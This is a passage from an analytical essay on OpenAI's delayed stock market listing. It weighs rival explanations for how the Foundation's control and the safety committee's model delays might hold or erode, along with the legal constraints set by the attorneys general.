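When OpenAI disclosed its confidential filing in June 2026, it said a listing might take a while because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing instead the work that safety and alignment would require, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). Both reasons may be true, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

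The rival explanations lead to different expectations about a listed OpenAI.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Need for capital | Pressure to weaken the Foundation peaks just before a share sale, when investors can still refuse to buy |
| Competition | The safety committee delays fewer models whenever a rival is ahead |
| Staff with equity | Employees resist long delays, especially those who have not yet sold their shares |
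| Amount of power | OpenAI seeks an override clause like Anthropic's |
| Legal origin | The Foundation keeps its right to appoint directors, since a charity cannot easily give it away |
| Outside pressure | The safeguards hold for as long as the attorneys general keep paying attention |
| Guardians do too much | Years of calm, then a sudden and damaging confrontation under directors nobody has heard of yet |
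| Amoral drift | No confrontation, only fewer and shorter delays |

Hart and Zingales's takeover mechanism should not work at OpenAI, because a bidder could buy every ordinary share and still be unable to appoint a director. Drift would have to come through employees and the need for new money. A stock market listing might calm employees somewhat, because those who had already sold their shares would lose less from a delayed model than the staff of 2023 stood to lose from the company's collapse.

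Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis in the short run. The present directors presumably got their seats because people expected them to behave differently from their predecessors. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would now achieve less, and engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere. Over decades, Fried and Reiter expect the risk to rise, because nobody can predict who later directors will be or what they will care about.

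Fried also told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. Such a request would be more informative than anything in the past record. It would show that the need for investors' money conflicted with the Foundation's control, and the officials' answer would show how much influence they still had. OpenAI could present an override clause as normal, because investors have already bought Anthropic's shares with one in place. But OpenAI's agreement with California requires the Foundation to keep the right to appoint directors, and the attorney general could block the request by declining to sign an amendment.
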